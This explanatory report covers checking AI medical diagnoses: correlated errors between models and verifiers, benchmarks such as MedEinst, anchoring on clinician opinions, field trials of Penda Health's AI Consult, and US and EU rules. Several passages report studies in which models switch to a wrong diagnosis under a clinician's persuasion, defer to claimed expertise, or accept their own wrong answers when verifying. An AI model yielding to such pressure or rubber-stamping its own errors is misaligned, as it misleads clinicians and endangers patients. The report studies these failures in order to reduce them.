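When the verifier and the model make mostly the same errors, the verifier accepts 80 of the 100 wrong diagnoses. Doctors might even prefer this verifier, because it rejects so few correct diagnoses. A program that accepted every diagnosis would also be 90% accurate.

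Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for how often two systems go wrong together:

P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ × √[p₁(1 − p₁)] × √[p₂(1 − p₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates, and ρ is the correlation between the errors. With both rates at 10%, the model and the check would both be wrong in 1% of cases if their errors were independent. A correlation of 0.44 raises that to 5%, which is half of the model's errors, and a correlation of 0.78 raises it to 8%.

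Systems often fail together even when different people built them. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) cites a 1986 experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 independently developed versions of a program through a million tests each. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Some inputs are harder than others, just as patients with unusual symptoms are harder to diagnose.

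Language models show the same pattern. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine models gave about as much information as two independent models would. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such item.

A hospital can measure how often the clinician and the model are both wrong on its own cases. Amoei and colleagues give a hypothetical audit of 1,000 cases in which only the clinician is wrong in 8%, only the model is wrong in 6%, and both are wrong in 1.5%. The model is therefore wrong in 7.5% of cases, and the clinician would catch 80% of those errors (6.0/7.5), compared with 90.5% if the clinician's and model's errors were independent.

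Showing that errors are independent takes much more data. Amoei and colleagues suggest rejecting a model if it and the clinicians fail together more than 1.2 times as often as independence predicts. At the error rates in their example, a model and clinicians whose errors were truly independent would pass this test in only 3% of 1,000-case audits and 60% of 20,000-case audits.

### Changing one finding so that a competitor becomes correct

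The Einstellung effect is the tendency to persist with a familiar solution when another one fits better. *MedEinst* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measures this effect in diagnosis, using 5,383 pairs of cases that cover 49 diseases. The two cases in a pair are almost identical, but one discriminating finding differs and changes the correct diagnosis to a close competitor.

One pair of cases describes a 22-year-old man with sudden, knife-like chest pain, shortness of breath, a fast heartbeat and low blood oxygen. Members of his family have had a collapsed lung. In the original case, he has had one himself, and that is the correct diagnosis. The altered case replaces his own history with a deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot that usually forms in the leg and can travel to the lungs. The correct diagnosis is now a pulmonary embolism, but Chen and colleagues' baseline model still chose a collapsed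 lung.

The main measure is the trap rate, which is how often a model that solved the original case in a pair gave the same diagnosis for the altered case. Chen and colleagues also report how often each model solved both cases, which makes it possible to calculate the last two columns of this table.

| Model | Originals solved | Kept the old diagnosis (trap rate) | Changed to the correct one | Named another condition |
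|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.3% | 51.9% | 29% | 19% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.6% | 60.9% | 20% | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.1% | 43.0% | 29% | 28% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that more capable models are more prone to the effect because they have learned common patterns too well. The comparison between GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 doesn't support this. Claude had a lower trap rate, but it was no better at finding the new diagnosis and instead gave a third answer more often.

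In more than 35% of GPT-5's errors, its reasoning never mentioned the changed finding. In the rest, it mentioned the finding but gave it too little thought or explained it away. A verifier running on the same model could easily make the same mistakes, although the benchmark tests only diagnosis, not verification.

### How well the altered cases measure the effect

The patients come from DDXPlus, a synthetic dataset, and a language model rewrote their records as first-person accounts. The correct answers therefore depend on DDXPlus's table of diseases and symptoms, which may not match real patients.

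Chen and colleagues also kept only cases in which the true disease and its closest competitor differed in probability by less than half a percentage point. This makes the changed finding matter, but it also makes the original cases very ambiguous. Tossing a coin between the two diagnoses would solve 50% of the original cases and give a trap rate of 50%, close to GPT-5's figures, so the trap rate alone can't distinguish stubbornness from guessing. The evidence that GPT-5 often failed to mention the changed finding is more informative.

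GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 decided which pairs to include. Chen and colleagues also tested these three models on the finished benchmark. Choosing the pairs could have given the models an advantage, but they still did badly. As judges, the models saw the intended diagnosis and judged whether the altered case made it plausible and likely, and each pair needed two votes. A vote did not require the intended diagnosis to be more likely than the old one, so the old one may still be defensible in some pairs.

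The judging results also give some support for differential checks. In every pair, at least two of the three models accepted the new diagnosis when they saw its name, but GPT-5 and Gemini seldom reached it unaided. Naming the right competing diagnosis might be enough for a model to recognize the evidence for it. But the judges may also have been too quick to accept the diagnosis they were shown.

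Four physicians reviewed 1,500 of the pairs. They answered seven yes-or-no questions about each, including whether the diagnoses were appropriate and the edits minimal. They approved 96.1%, with substantial agreement (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.79), so faulty pairs are unlikely to explain trap rates above 50%. The paper gives no trap rate for physicians, so it is unclear how much better they would do.

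The tested models date from 2025 or earlier, and no MedEinst scores for newer ones seem to be available. *SUP-MIMIC* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also doesn't cover newer models, but it uses real intensive care records. It matched patients who had a disease with similar patients who didn't, and asked models whether each patient had it. GPT-4o was correct for 68% of patients but got both patients in a pair right only 37% of the time. If its two answers had been independent, it would have got both right about 46% of the time, so it tended to give both patients the same answer. Some pairs may have been impossible to tell apart, because the models saw only structured data from the first 24 hours, without notes or scan reports.

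### Penalizing a diagnosis for what is missing

Chen and colleagues also built ECR-Agent, which makes a model look for the evidence that separates its candidate diagnoses. The model lists five possible diagnoses and separately records each finding as present, absent or not mentioned. It then searches medical databases for features that distinguish the candidates. For each disease, it asks what else the patient should have, rereads the case, and adds a penalty for any expected finding that it still can't find. The score for a diagnosis d is:

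S(d) = w₁ × matches − w₂ × conflicts − w₃ × missing findings

The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ set how much each count matters. A language model makes the final decision using these scores, its first impression and similar solved cases. The system built its memory of solved cases from 853 training cases, with GPT-5 correcting its mistakes.

| Version | Originals solved | Trap rate | Changed to the correct diagnosis |
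|---|---|---|---|
| Base model (Qwen3-32B) | 40.3% | 43.5% | 29% |
| With evidence checks | 55.5% | 38.3% | 36% |
| With evidence checks and memory | 69.5% | 33.8% | 35% |

ECR-Agent solved both cases in 24.2% of all pairs, about twice its base model's 11.9%. But most of that gain came from solving more of the original cases. When it had solved an original, it found the new diagnosis only slightly more often than the base model did. The memory lowered the trap rate further but did not make switches to the new diagnosis more accurate. The training cases came from the same source as the test cases, so some of the improvement may not carry over to a hospital.

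ECR-Agent also made two reasoning errors in the example of the 22-year-old man. It treated his earlier blood clot as ruling out a collapsed lung, although a patient can have both. It also penalized that diagnosis because no scan had shown a collapsed lung, although the case didn't mention a scan. VeriDx would leave unresolved whether a scan would show one.

Two systems in which several copies of the base model discuss the case did little to fix the problem. Their trap rates were 40.3% and 41.7%, and they solved fewer originals than the base model did alone. Discussion can correct random slips but doesn't reliably correct a mistake that every participant makes.

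### What happens when the checker sees an answer first

A verifier that reads the predicted diagnosis is in much the same position as a model that reads a doctor's opinion before giving its own. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) studied the effect of doctors' opinions on 21 configurations of eight models, using 61 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The models first diagnosed each case alone. They then saw the case with an expert's differential diagnosis and recommendations for next steps, and were told to do their own analysis.

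Despite the instruction, the models' differentials became more like the expert's. They shared at least three conditions with the expert's list in 65.8% of simulations before the models saw that list and 93.5% afterwards. The expert's list contained the correct diagnosis, and the models included that diagnosis 20.4 percentage points more often after reading the list, partly because they copied from it.

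When the clinician's list omitted the correct diagnosis, the models included it 5.4 points less often on average than when they worked alone. GPT-4o lost 29.8 points and GPT-5 without reasoning lost 10.4, but GPT-5's higher reasoning settings lost 1.7 to 4.4, and Gemini 3 Pro lost almost nothing. A bad suggestion might therefore have fairly little effect on a current verifier when it writes its own list.

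Direct arguments were more persuasive. Lopez and colleagues had a simulated clinician argue for a plausible wrong diagnosis after the model had chosen the right one. GPT-4o switched to the wrong diagnosis 97% of the time, Claude Opus 4.5 with extended thinking about 43%, and GPT-5 with reasoning 6% to 7%. But when GPT-5 with reasoning was wrong and the clinician argued for the correct diagnosis, it changed its answer only 26% to 28% of the time. Rarely changing its answer protects a verifier from persuasive, mistaken explanations, but it doesn't make the verifier better at telling good explanations from bad ones.

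The stated source of an opinion can also affect a model's accuracy. *ROUNDS* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models a wrong diagnosis and attributed it either to experienced clinicians or to neighbors with no medical training. Every model's final accuracy was lower when the diagnosis was attributed to clinicians, by 4.6 to 38.2 points. In a stricter test with GPT-5-mini that changed only the description of the source, accuracy was 64.9% with clinicians and 71.8% with neighbors. Most of these models were small, but the result is a good reason not to tell a verifier that a prediction comes from an expert diagnostic system.

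### Hiding the prediction

The simplest remedy is to have the verifier diagnose the patient before it sees the prediction. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomized trial of clinicians working with a model. Amoei and colleagues cite a later analysis of 58 cases from the trial, in which the model reproduced every diagnosis on the clinician's list 48% of the time when it answered after the clinician and 3% of the time when it answered first.

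Hiding the prediction prevents copying, but the verifier can still make the same mistake by itself. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked six small models to check their own answers to questions about medical images, and the models accepted 71% of the wrong ones. When the models solved the questions again without seeing their earlier answers, they made the same error, or one compatible with it, 79% of the time. Checking the original answers against these new ones let through 83% to 95% of wrong answers, depending on the dataset, which was worse than letting the models see the original answers while checking.

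Jin and colleagues got better results from MirageCheck, which uses a rival answer to decide what to look for. Suppose the proposed answer is pneumonia and the rival is fluid from heart failure. The model might ask a neutral question to distinguish them, such as whether the shadow affects one lung or both. A fresh copy of the model then examines the image without seeing either answer. The model compares this observation with both answers, in random order, and keeps the proposed answer only if the observation supports it.

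MirageCheck accepted 39.5% of wrong answers on average, compared with 58.9% for the best alternative. But it also rejected about 38% of correct answers, compared with 26%, so part of the improvement came from rejecting more answers overall. The method is still promising for differential checks because the rival answer determines which evidence to examine but doesn't count for or against the original answer. Its main weakness is that the rival comes from the model's second attempt, which usually repeats the first error. A clinical guideline could supply a competing diagnosis that the model wouldn't have produced.

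Sometimes the verifier has to see the prediction, for example to grade the agent's reasoning, and a warning can help. When Lopez and colleagues added a statement that the clinician wasn't confident, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash included the correct diagnosis at least as often as they did without the clinician's list, even when the list omitted that diagnosis. The models also still benefited from good advice.

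### Using a different model, a doctor or fixed rules

A different model should at least be less biased toward the original answer. In Jin and colleagues' experiment, the odds that a verifier accepted a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when it had produced that answer itself. GLEAN uses the same model as agent and judge, so its published results already reflect this bias, and a different judge might improve them.

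The benefit may be small, though. Gorbett and colleagues compared pairs of models from the same family with pairs from different families, using simple classifiers that predict from each model's internal activity whether a claim is true. Choosing different families lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Each model's accuracy mattered as much as the correlation, so a weaker verifier from another company could easily be worse than a strong one from the same company.

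Better models may also share more errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that pairs of accurate models were more likely to agree when both were wrong. On one benchmark, a Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

Adding more models doesn't necessarily help either. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that missed a multiple-choice question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%, but the vote could not show which one. An open-ended diagnosis has more possible wrong answers, so models may disagree more often, which would at least alert the doctor.

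Gorbett and colleagues also describe a way to find some shared errors without knowing the right answer, which is to ask two models about a claim and its opposite, such as "this result favors pancreatitis over cholecystitis" and "this result favors cholecystitis over pancreatitis". If both models accept both claims, both must have made a mistake. But the test misses the error if both models consistently read the result backwards.

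Doctors are probably a more independent check than another model. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) compared physicians and models on 2,133 written cases. According to Amoei and colleagues, the physicians' errors differed more from the models' than the models' errors did from each other. This advantage can disappear if doctors see the model's answer first. In a trial that Amoei and colleagues cite, incorrect advice from a model lowered physicians' accuracy by 14 to 18 points, even after 20 hours of training in using AI.

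The same problem affects audits of a verifier. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of AI-written clinical notes, counts a clinician's agreement with the machine's verdict as a measurement only if the clinician hadn't seen that verdict, and otherwise calls it an endorsement. Auditors also need to examine cases the verifier accepted, because the cases it flagged can reveal only false alarms. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), a clinical expert reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing any verdicts, to estimate how many errors the verifier had missed.

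Another option is to check the model with a program that follows fixed rules. DXplain, a diagnostic system that Massachusetts General Hospital has developed since the 1980s, links more than 2,680 diseases to more than 6,100 findings, according to *Dedicated AI Expert System vs Generative AI With Large Language Model*. A persuasive explanation can't influence such a program, and its mistakes come from gaps in its database instead of habits learned from text. This makes it a plausible check on a language model, though a hospital would still need to measure how often the two make the same mistakes. Someone also has to enter the findings, and if a language model does this and leaves out the old blood clot, the program will fail too.

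### New tests and misread records

A new test can expose an error that the model and the verifier both made with the old evidence. Suppose both ignore the young man's blood clot and rate a collapsed lung five times as likely as a pulmonary embolism. If a scan detects 95% of embolisms and gives a false positive in 5% of other patients, a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 19. That result would make the embolism nearly four times as likely as the collapsed lung, even if both systems still ignored the clot.

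Cao and Chen's VeriDx passes the results of any added test to later stages. But a system that has missed the embolism is unlikely to order the scan for it, which is another argument for a standing list of must-not-miss diagnoses.

An error in the record is harder to detect because it affects every comparison in the same way. In the earlier cholecystitis example, recording the high lipase result as normal would change the odds from 11 to 1 for pancreatitis to 15 to 1 for cholecystitis. A different model, a doctor and a rule-based program would probably all reach the same wrong conclusion, and their agreement would look reassuring.

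Models are also poor at questioning what they read. In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) gave nine models reports of clinical trials in which they had replaced the real treatment with a nonsense word, an unrelated medicine, an everyday object or a toxic substance. The models mostly accepted the results and answered with confidence. Even when the models were told to be skeptical, the replacements raised each model's rate of "uncertain" answers by less than 13 percentage points on average. An altered blood result would be much harder to notice than a trial that used mustard gas as the treatment.

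Omissions are a particular risk when a model summarizes the record. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* reports that model judges tend to overlook information that is missing from AI-written notes. If an agent's summary leaves out a swollen calf, a verifier that reads only the summary can't count it as evidence for an embolism. The verifier should read the original notes and take test results directly from the hospital's systems. If the original entry is wrong, perhaps because the laboratory mixed up two blood samples, only a repeat test or another look at the patient is likely to reveal the error.

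## The safety case for checking diagnoses before they reach patients

A safety case consists of a claim that a system's risk is acceptable in a particular setting, an argument for that claim, and evidence for each step of the argument. Engineers write safety cases for nuclear plants, railways and oil rigs. A hospital that wants to use a model to diagnose patients could write one too, with a differential check as one of the safeguards.

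The claim in a safety case has to be specific enough that it could be shown to be false. An example is that among adults who come to a hospital's emergency department with abdominal pain, at most 8% of the model's diagnoses that pass the check are wrong. "The check makes diagnosis safer" is too vague. The hospital would also have to justify the 8% limit, perhaps by comparing it with the error rate of its doctors for similar patients.

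The argument that a differential check reduces harmful wrong diagnoses has four premises:

1. When the model is wrong, the correct diagnosis is usually among the competing diagnoses.
2. The check usually detects that the correct diagnosis fits better.
3. The alarm leads to the right action.
4. False alarms don't do enough harm to cancel the gain.

The rates for the first three multiply. If coverage is 80%, the check detects 70% of the errors it covers, and doctors respond correctly to 80% of those alarms, the hospital corrects about 45% of the model's errors (0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8). More than half of the errors still reach patients, even though each rate is at least 70%.

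### A thousand patients and 150 wrong diagnoses

Suppose a model diagnoses 1,000 patients and is wrong about 150 of them. With 80% coverage, the list of competing diagnoses includes the correct one for 120 of the 150. If the check detects 70% of those 120 errors, it catches 84 and misses 36. It also misses the 30 errors for which the correct diagnosis wasn't on the list, so 66 errors pass in total. A 10% false-alarm rate among the 850 correct diagnoses adds 85 false alarms, so about half of all alarms flag real errors.

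The check could detect far fewer errors if it shares the model's blind spots. The table compares detection rates of 70% and 35%, keeping all the other illustrative figures the same.

| | 70% detection | 35% detection |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong diagnoses caught | 84 | 42 |
| Wrong diagnoses that pass | 66 | 108 |
| False alarms | 85 | 85 |
| Share of alarms that are justified | 50% | 33% |
| Error rate among diagnoses that pass | 7.9% | 12.4% |

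The check just meets the 8% limit at 70% detection but misses it by a wide margin at 35%. At the lower rate, doctors still have to deal with three-quarters as many alarms as at the higher rate, for half the benefit.

A better model makes the alarms less credible. If the model were wrong about only 50 patients, the check would catch 28 errors and raise 95 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in four would be justified. The diagnoses that pass would be safer, with an error rate of 2.5%, but doctors might start to ignore the alarms. The hospital could raise the threshold for an alarm, but the check would then miss more errors.

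### What to do after an alarm

The hospital could replace the diagnosis automatically, withhold it, order a test or refer the patient to a clinician. The next table shows how many wrong diagnoses would reach patients, assuming that a clinician correctly diagnoses 80% of flagged patients and a test identifies the right diagnosis 90% of the time.

| Response | 70% detection | 35% detection |
|---|---|---|
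| No check | 150 | 150 |
| Replace with the competing diagnosis | 151 | 193 |
| Refer to a clinician | 100 | 133 |
| Order a test | 83 | 121 |
| Withhold the diagnosis | 66, with 169 patients undiagnosed | 108, with 127 patients undiagnosed |

Even at 70% detection, automatic replacement does slightly worse than having no check, because it corrects 84 wrong diagnoses but replaces 85 correct ones with wrong ones. It makes sense only if alarms are right much more often than they are wrong. Automatic changes are less risky when they only add something, such as a test or another condition to consider. Cao and Chen's VeriDx mostly makes changes of this kind.

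Withholding lets the fewest wrong diagnoses through, but it deprives 85 patients of a correct one. Someone else then has to diagnose all 169 flagged patients, which may be impossible in a clinic without a doctor. A milder option is to release the diagnosis as provisional. *ClinDEF* (2025), a test of clinical reasoning, gives full marks for accuracy on an uncertain case only if the model labels its diagnosis as preliminary or still to be ruled out, and explains why.

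A test helps because it adds evidence that neither the model nor the check had. The test should distinguish between the competing diagnoses. *MeDxAgent* (2026) uses an agent for this purpose, which receives the three leading diagnoses and lists the missing information. Its instructions prioritize information that would most shift confidence between the candidates, and information that could reveal a serious disease.

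*MedClarify* (Wong, Heesen and colleagues, 2026) drafts questions that might refute the leading diagnosis or confirm a less likely one, then calculates which should reduce uncertainty most and asks it. Closely related diagnoses add less to the uncertainty than unrelated ones, so the system doesn't waste questions on telling two forms of pneumonia apart.

In one case, a 50-year-old man had had severe lower chest pain for an hour. An ordinary model asked ten questions, mostly about the heart, lungs and blood vessels, and diagnosed acute coronary syndrome. MedClarify also asked whether the pain spread to his back, whether he had nausea and whether he had been drinking alcohol. It correctly diagnosed pancreatitis.

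Wong and colleagues tested the system on 469 cases after hiding the symptoms, history, examination and test results. It was right 26.9 percentage points more often than a model that answered immediately, but only 5.7 points more often than one that asked questions without the calculation. Most of the benefit therefore came from asking questions rather than from the calculation. The patients were simulated, so the answers were free and immediate, whereas a real scan takes time and can carry risks.

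Referring flagged patients to a clinician helps only if the clinician diagnoses them accurately enough. At 70% detection, the clinician must correctly diagnose just over half of the flagged patients to reduce the number of errors. At 35% detection, the clinician must correctly diagnose 67% of them. Flagged patients are probably harder to diagnose than average, so a clinician's usual accuracy may be a poor guide to their accuracy on these patients.

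The clinician may also defer to the model, a tendency called automation bias. *The 5R's of large language model‐assisted diagnosis* (Barish, Auerbach and Ranji, 2026) advises hospital doctors to do their own reasoning before consulting a model and, if it agrees with them completely, to ask it to argue against their leading diagnosis.

Barish and colleagues give the example of a woman with stomach cancer whose breathing got worse despite treatment for pneumonia and heart failure. A model suggested that her chemotherapy drug had damaged her lungs. Her doctor consulted lung specialists before changing the treatment, and the patient improved. Checking a suggestion this way takes time, and Barish and colleagues advise against using language models in emergencies that require immediate action.

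### Why dangerous conditions need their own list

The 1,000-patient example counts every error equally, but a check could catch 84 errors and still miss every overlooked heart attack and pulmonary embolism.

How probable a condition must be before it deserves a test depends on the harm of missing it. Let p be its probability, H the harm of missing it and C the harm of an unnecessary test. If the test is reliable, it is worth doing when:

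p × H > (1 − p) × C, or equivalently p > C / (C + H)

If missing a pulmonary embolism is 99 times as harmful as an unnecessary scan, the threshold for scanning is a 1% probability. If missing a condition is only twice as harmful as an unnecessary test, the threshold is 33%. Comparing scores ignores these differences, so the dangerous conditions need a separate list with a threshold for each.

Asking a model to be more careful is a poor substitute for checking its diagnoses. When Li and colleagues instructed models to include safety-critical diagnoses, the models covered more of them, but their lists became so much longer that they were considerably less useful. *ClinDEF* instead gives a model zero for its whole differential diagnosis if it fails to consider the most dangerous cause of a symptom, such as bleeding around the brain in a patient with a headache.

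AegisDx, described by Ma, Giuffrè and colleagues (2026) in *A safety-oriented hypothetico-deductive framework for AI-assisted differential diagnosis*, builds the separate list into diagnosis. Separate components propose diagnoses, screen for must-not-miss conditions, check the reasoning against medical evidence and suggest next steps. The system was tested on published emergency cases, and physicians had agreed on the must-not-miss conditions for each one. AegisDx placed at least one of these conditions among its top three diagnoses 78.0% of the time, compared with 52.0% for what appears to be the same underlying model working alone.

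Ordinary accuracy also improved, with the correct diagnosis in the top three for 85.7% of the emergency cases, up from 68.6%. The "at least one" standard is lenient, because a patient with chest pain may have several dangerous conditions to exclude, and listing one of them is enough. Even so, AegisDx listed none of the dangerous conditions in its top three in 22% of cases.

Ma and colleagues also had physicians compare AegisDx with GPT-5 on 43 real emergency department notes, without knowing which system wrote each answer. The average safety score was 4.55 out of 5 for AegisDx and 4.31 for GPT-5. The difference was statistically significant but small, and the scores measure physicians' opinions of the answers, not harm to patients. These results support screening for dangerous conditions when a system writes its diagnosis, but they don't establish how often the same screening would catch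 another model's mistakes.

A 1% threshold also produces many negative tests. Among patients whose probability is exactly 1%, 99 scans in 100 would be negative. The list should therefore be short, and hospitals should use cheap, low-risk tests first where they can.

### A safety net in Kenyan clinics

The largest field studies of an AI safety net come from Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Kenya. Its clinicians are mostly clinical officers, who have less training than doctors but diagnose and treat patients on their own. A tool called AI Consult uses GPT-4o to review their notes, tests, diagnoses and treatment plans during the visit. It shows green for no concerns, yellow for an optional warning, and red for a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge.

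Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the tool. Independent physicians rated a sample of the visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. Clinicians with it made 16% fewer diagnostic errors, with errors in about 29% of visits compared with about 35% for those without it.

OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis. The physicians rated written notes, and clinicians with the tool wrote longer ones, so part of the improvement may be in the documentation. Pairs of physicians agreed only modestly on which visits contained a diagnostic error (Fleiss' kappa 0.23).

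The study gives unusually direct evidence that how clinicians respond to an alert matters. At first, about 35% to 40% of visits ended with an unresolved red alert, whether or not clinicians could see the alerts. Penda then made the tool faster and more reliable, coached its clinicians and showed them how they compared with their colleagues. The figure fell to 20% for clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% for the others. The reduction in diagnostic errors was 6% in the first month, which was not statistically significant, and 16% afterwards.

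The colors were informative but far from decisive. Physicians found diagnostic errors in 46.2% of visits that ended with a red alert for the diagnosis, 35.3% of those that ended in yellow and 20.5% of those that ended in green. A hospital that treated green as proof that the diagnosis was correct would have missed errors in about one in five of those visits.

Alerts also took up clinicians' time. The median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it. In early testing, the tool raised so many red alerts about missing details in the patient's history that Penda relaxed the threshold. When an alert came only as the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, the clinician had often already explained the plan and was reluctant to change it.

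*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), a later randomized trial, assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. Failure included unresolved symptoms that brought the patient back, unplanned emergency care and missed diagnoses. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher.

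The trial could reliably detect only a large effect, a halving of failures from 2% to 1%, so it could have missed a modest benefit. Expert reviewers again rated diagnoses as more appropriate with the tool, but patients' health did not measurably improve within two weeks. The systematic review *Real-World Effectiveness of AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support in Primary Care* (Jain, Wu and Wang, 2026) also describes the effects of such tools on patients as uncertain.

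Part of the reason may be that clinicians ignore advice. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92%. Clinicians followed it fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered 72% of the clinicians' decisions about the advice unjustified. If doctors treated the 84 justified alarms in the 1,000-patient example the same way, they would fully follow about 16 and ignore about 19.

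When clinicians do respond, an alert can lead to an examination that reveals the problem. Michigan Public (2026) reports that a clinical officer listened to an infant's heart and heard a whoosh that she says she would have missed without AI Consult. A specialist confirmed a heart defect and started treatment. Korom and colleagues describe another infant, who had vomiting, a fever and low oxygen. The tool raised several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing, but the clinician may never have seen them, and the child died.

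### Checking a clinician and checking a model

These studies are only indirect evidence for using a differential to check a model. AI Consult reviewed the whole visit and did not systematically compare the diagnosis with competing diagnoses. It also checked the work of people, and a language model probably shares fewer errors with people than with another language model.

The clinicians made many more errors than a strong diagnostic model should, so the tool had more to catch. They could also respond to an alert by asking another question or examining the patient again. A model working from a record can only request more information, which someone else has to collect.

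Clinicians also learned from the alerts. In the AI group, the share of visits in which the first alert in any category was red fell from 45% to 35% during the study. A diagnostic model, by contrast, will usually repeat its mistake with similar patients until its developers change it, although one correction can then help every patient. A hospital can keep an alarm from being overlooked by blocking the model's diagnosis until someone has dealt with the alarm, but a busy doctor may still approve the diagnosis without thinking.

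In Penda's control group, AI Consult ran silently and recorded the alerts it would have shown, a method that would also work well for testing a check on a model. A hospital could run a differential check silently while doctors diagnosed patients as usual, then compare its alarms with the diagnoses that follow-up confirmed. This would measure coverage, detection and false alarms before anyone relied on the check. Measuring how doctors respond to the alarms requires a trial.

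A silent test of 1,000 patients would be enough to roughly estimate overall detection. With 120 covered errors, a detection rate of 70% has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. Dangerous errors are much rarer. If the test included 10 and the check caught them all, the check could still be missing up to about 26% of such errors. Agweyu and colleagues had a similar problem with deaths and hospital admissions, and estimated that detecting a modest difference would take more than 100,000 patients.

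### What US and EU rules require

Neither US nor EU law requires anyone to check a model's diagnosis against competing ones, but both affect how a company can build and sell software that does this. In the US, the main question is whether the software is a medical device. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), explains four conditions that software must meet to avoid being one.

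| Condition | What it means for a differential check |
|---|---|
| It doesn't analyze medical images or signals | It can use a radiologist's report but not the scan itself |
| It works with accepted medical information | Symptoms, laboratory results and clinical guidelines qualify |
| It supports a health professional's judgment without replacing it | It can't give its verdict directly to patients or overrule the doctor |
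| The professional can review the basis for its recommendation | It must explain the comparison and leave time to read it |

A ranked list of possible diagnoses can meet these conditions. Software that gives a single diagnosis normally does not meet them, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one answer is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. One of its examples is a tool that names a single diagnosis when the alternatives are highly improbable. An alarm from a differential check means an alternative may be probable, so the doctor should see both diagnoses.

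The must-not-miss list is the part of the check most likely to get it classed as a medical device. In the FDA's public briefing *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), officials classed software that detects stroke or sepsis and alerts a professional as a device, because the decision is urgent. They did the same for software that uses ECG reports and blood results to identify possible heart attacks. Software that issues alerts or is used in acute care is not automatically a device, though. Much depends on whether the professional has time to consider the reasons for the recommendation.

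The officials said that a language model can meet the review condition too. The guidance recommends giving the professional a plain-language account of the method, the data behind it and the validation results, and saying when information is missing. A message such as "Pancreatitis fits better, and there is no lipase result" would be a good start toward following these recommendations. The guidance is not binding, and companies can meet the condition in other ways. If the check is a device, its maker may need FDA clearance or approval before selling it.

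The EU has no comparable exemption for software that a doctor can review. Under its Medical Device Regulation, software intended to help diagnose individual patients generally counts as a medical device. Rule 11 puts software that informs diagnostic decisions in at least class IIa, and in class IIb or III if those decisions could cause serious harm or death. An independent body must assess products in all three classes before they are sold. A check for must-not-miss conditions would probably fall in class IIb or III.

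AI in such devices also counts as high-risk under the EU's AI Act, and this year's amendments don't change that, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026). The Act's requirements for high-risk systems include risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. They do not apply to medical devices yet. According to the European Parliament, the amendments postpone them to August 2, 2028, for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws.

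The overlap may shrink before then. The amendments allow the EU to limit AI Act requirements where medical device law gives equivalent protection, as the law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI*. The European Commission has also proposed making the device rules the main framework for medical AI. For now, a company selling a differential check in the EU has to satisfy the Medical Device Regulation first.
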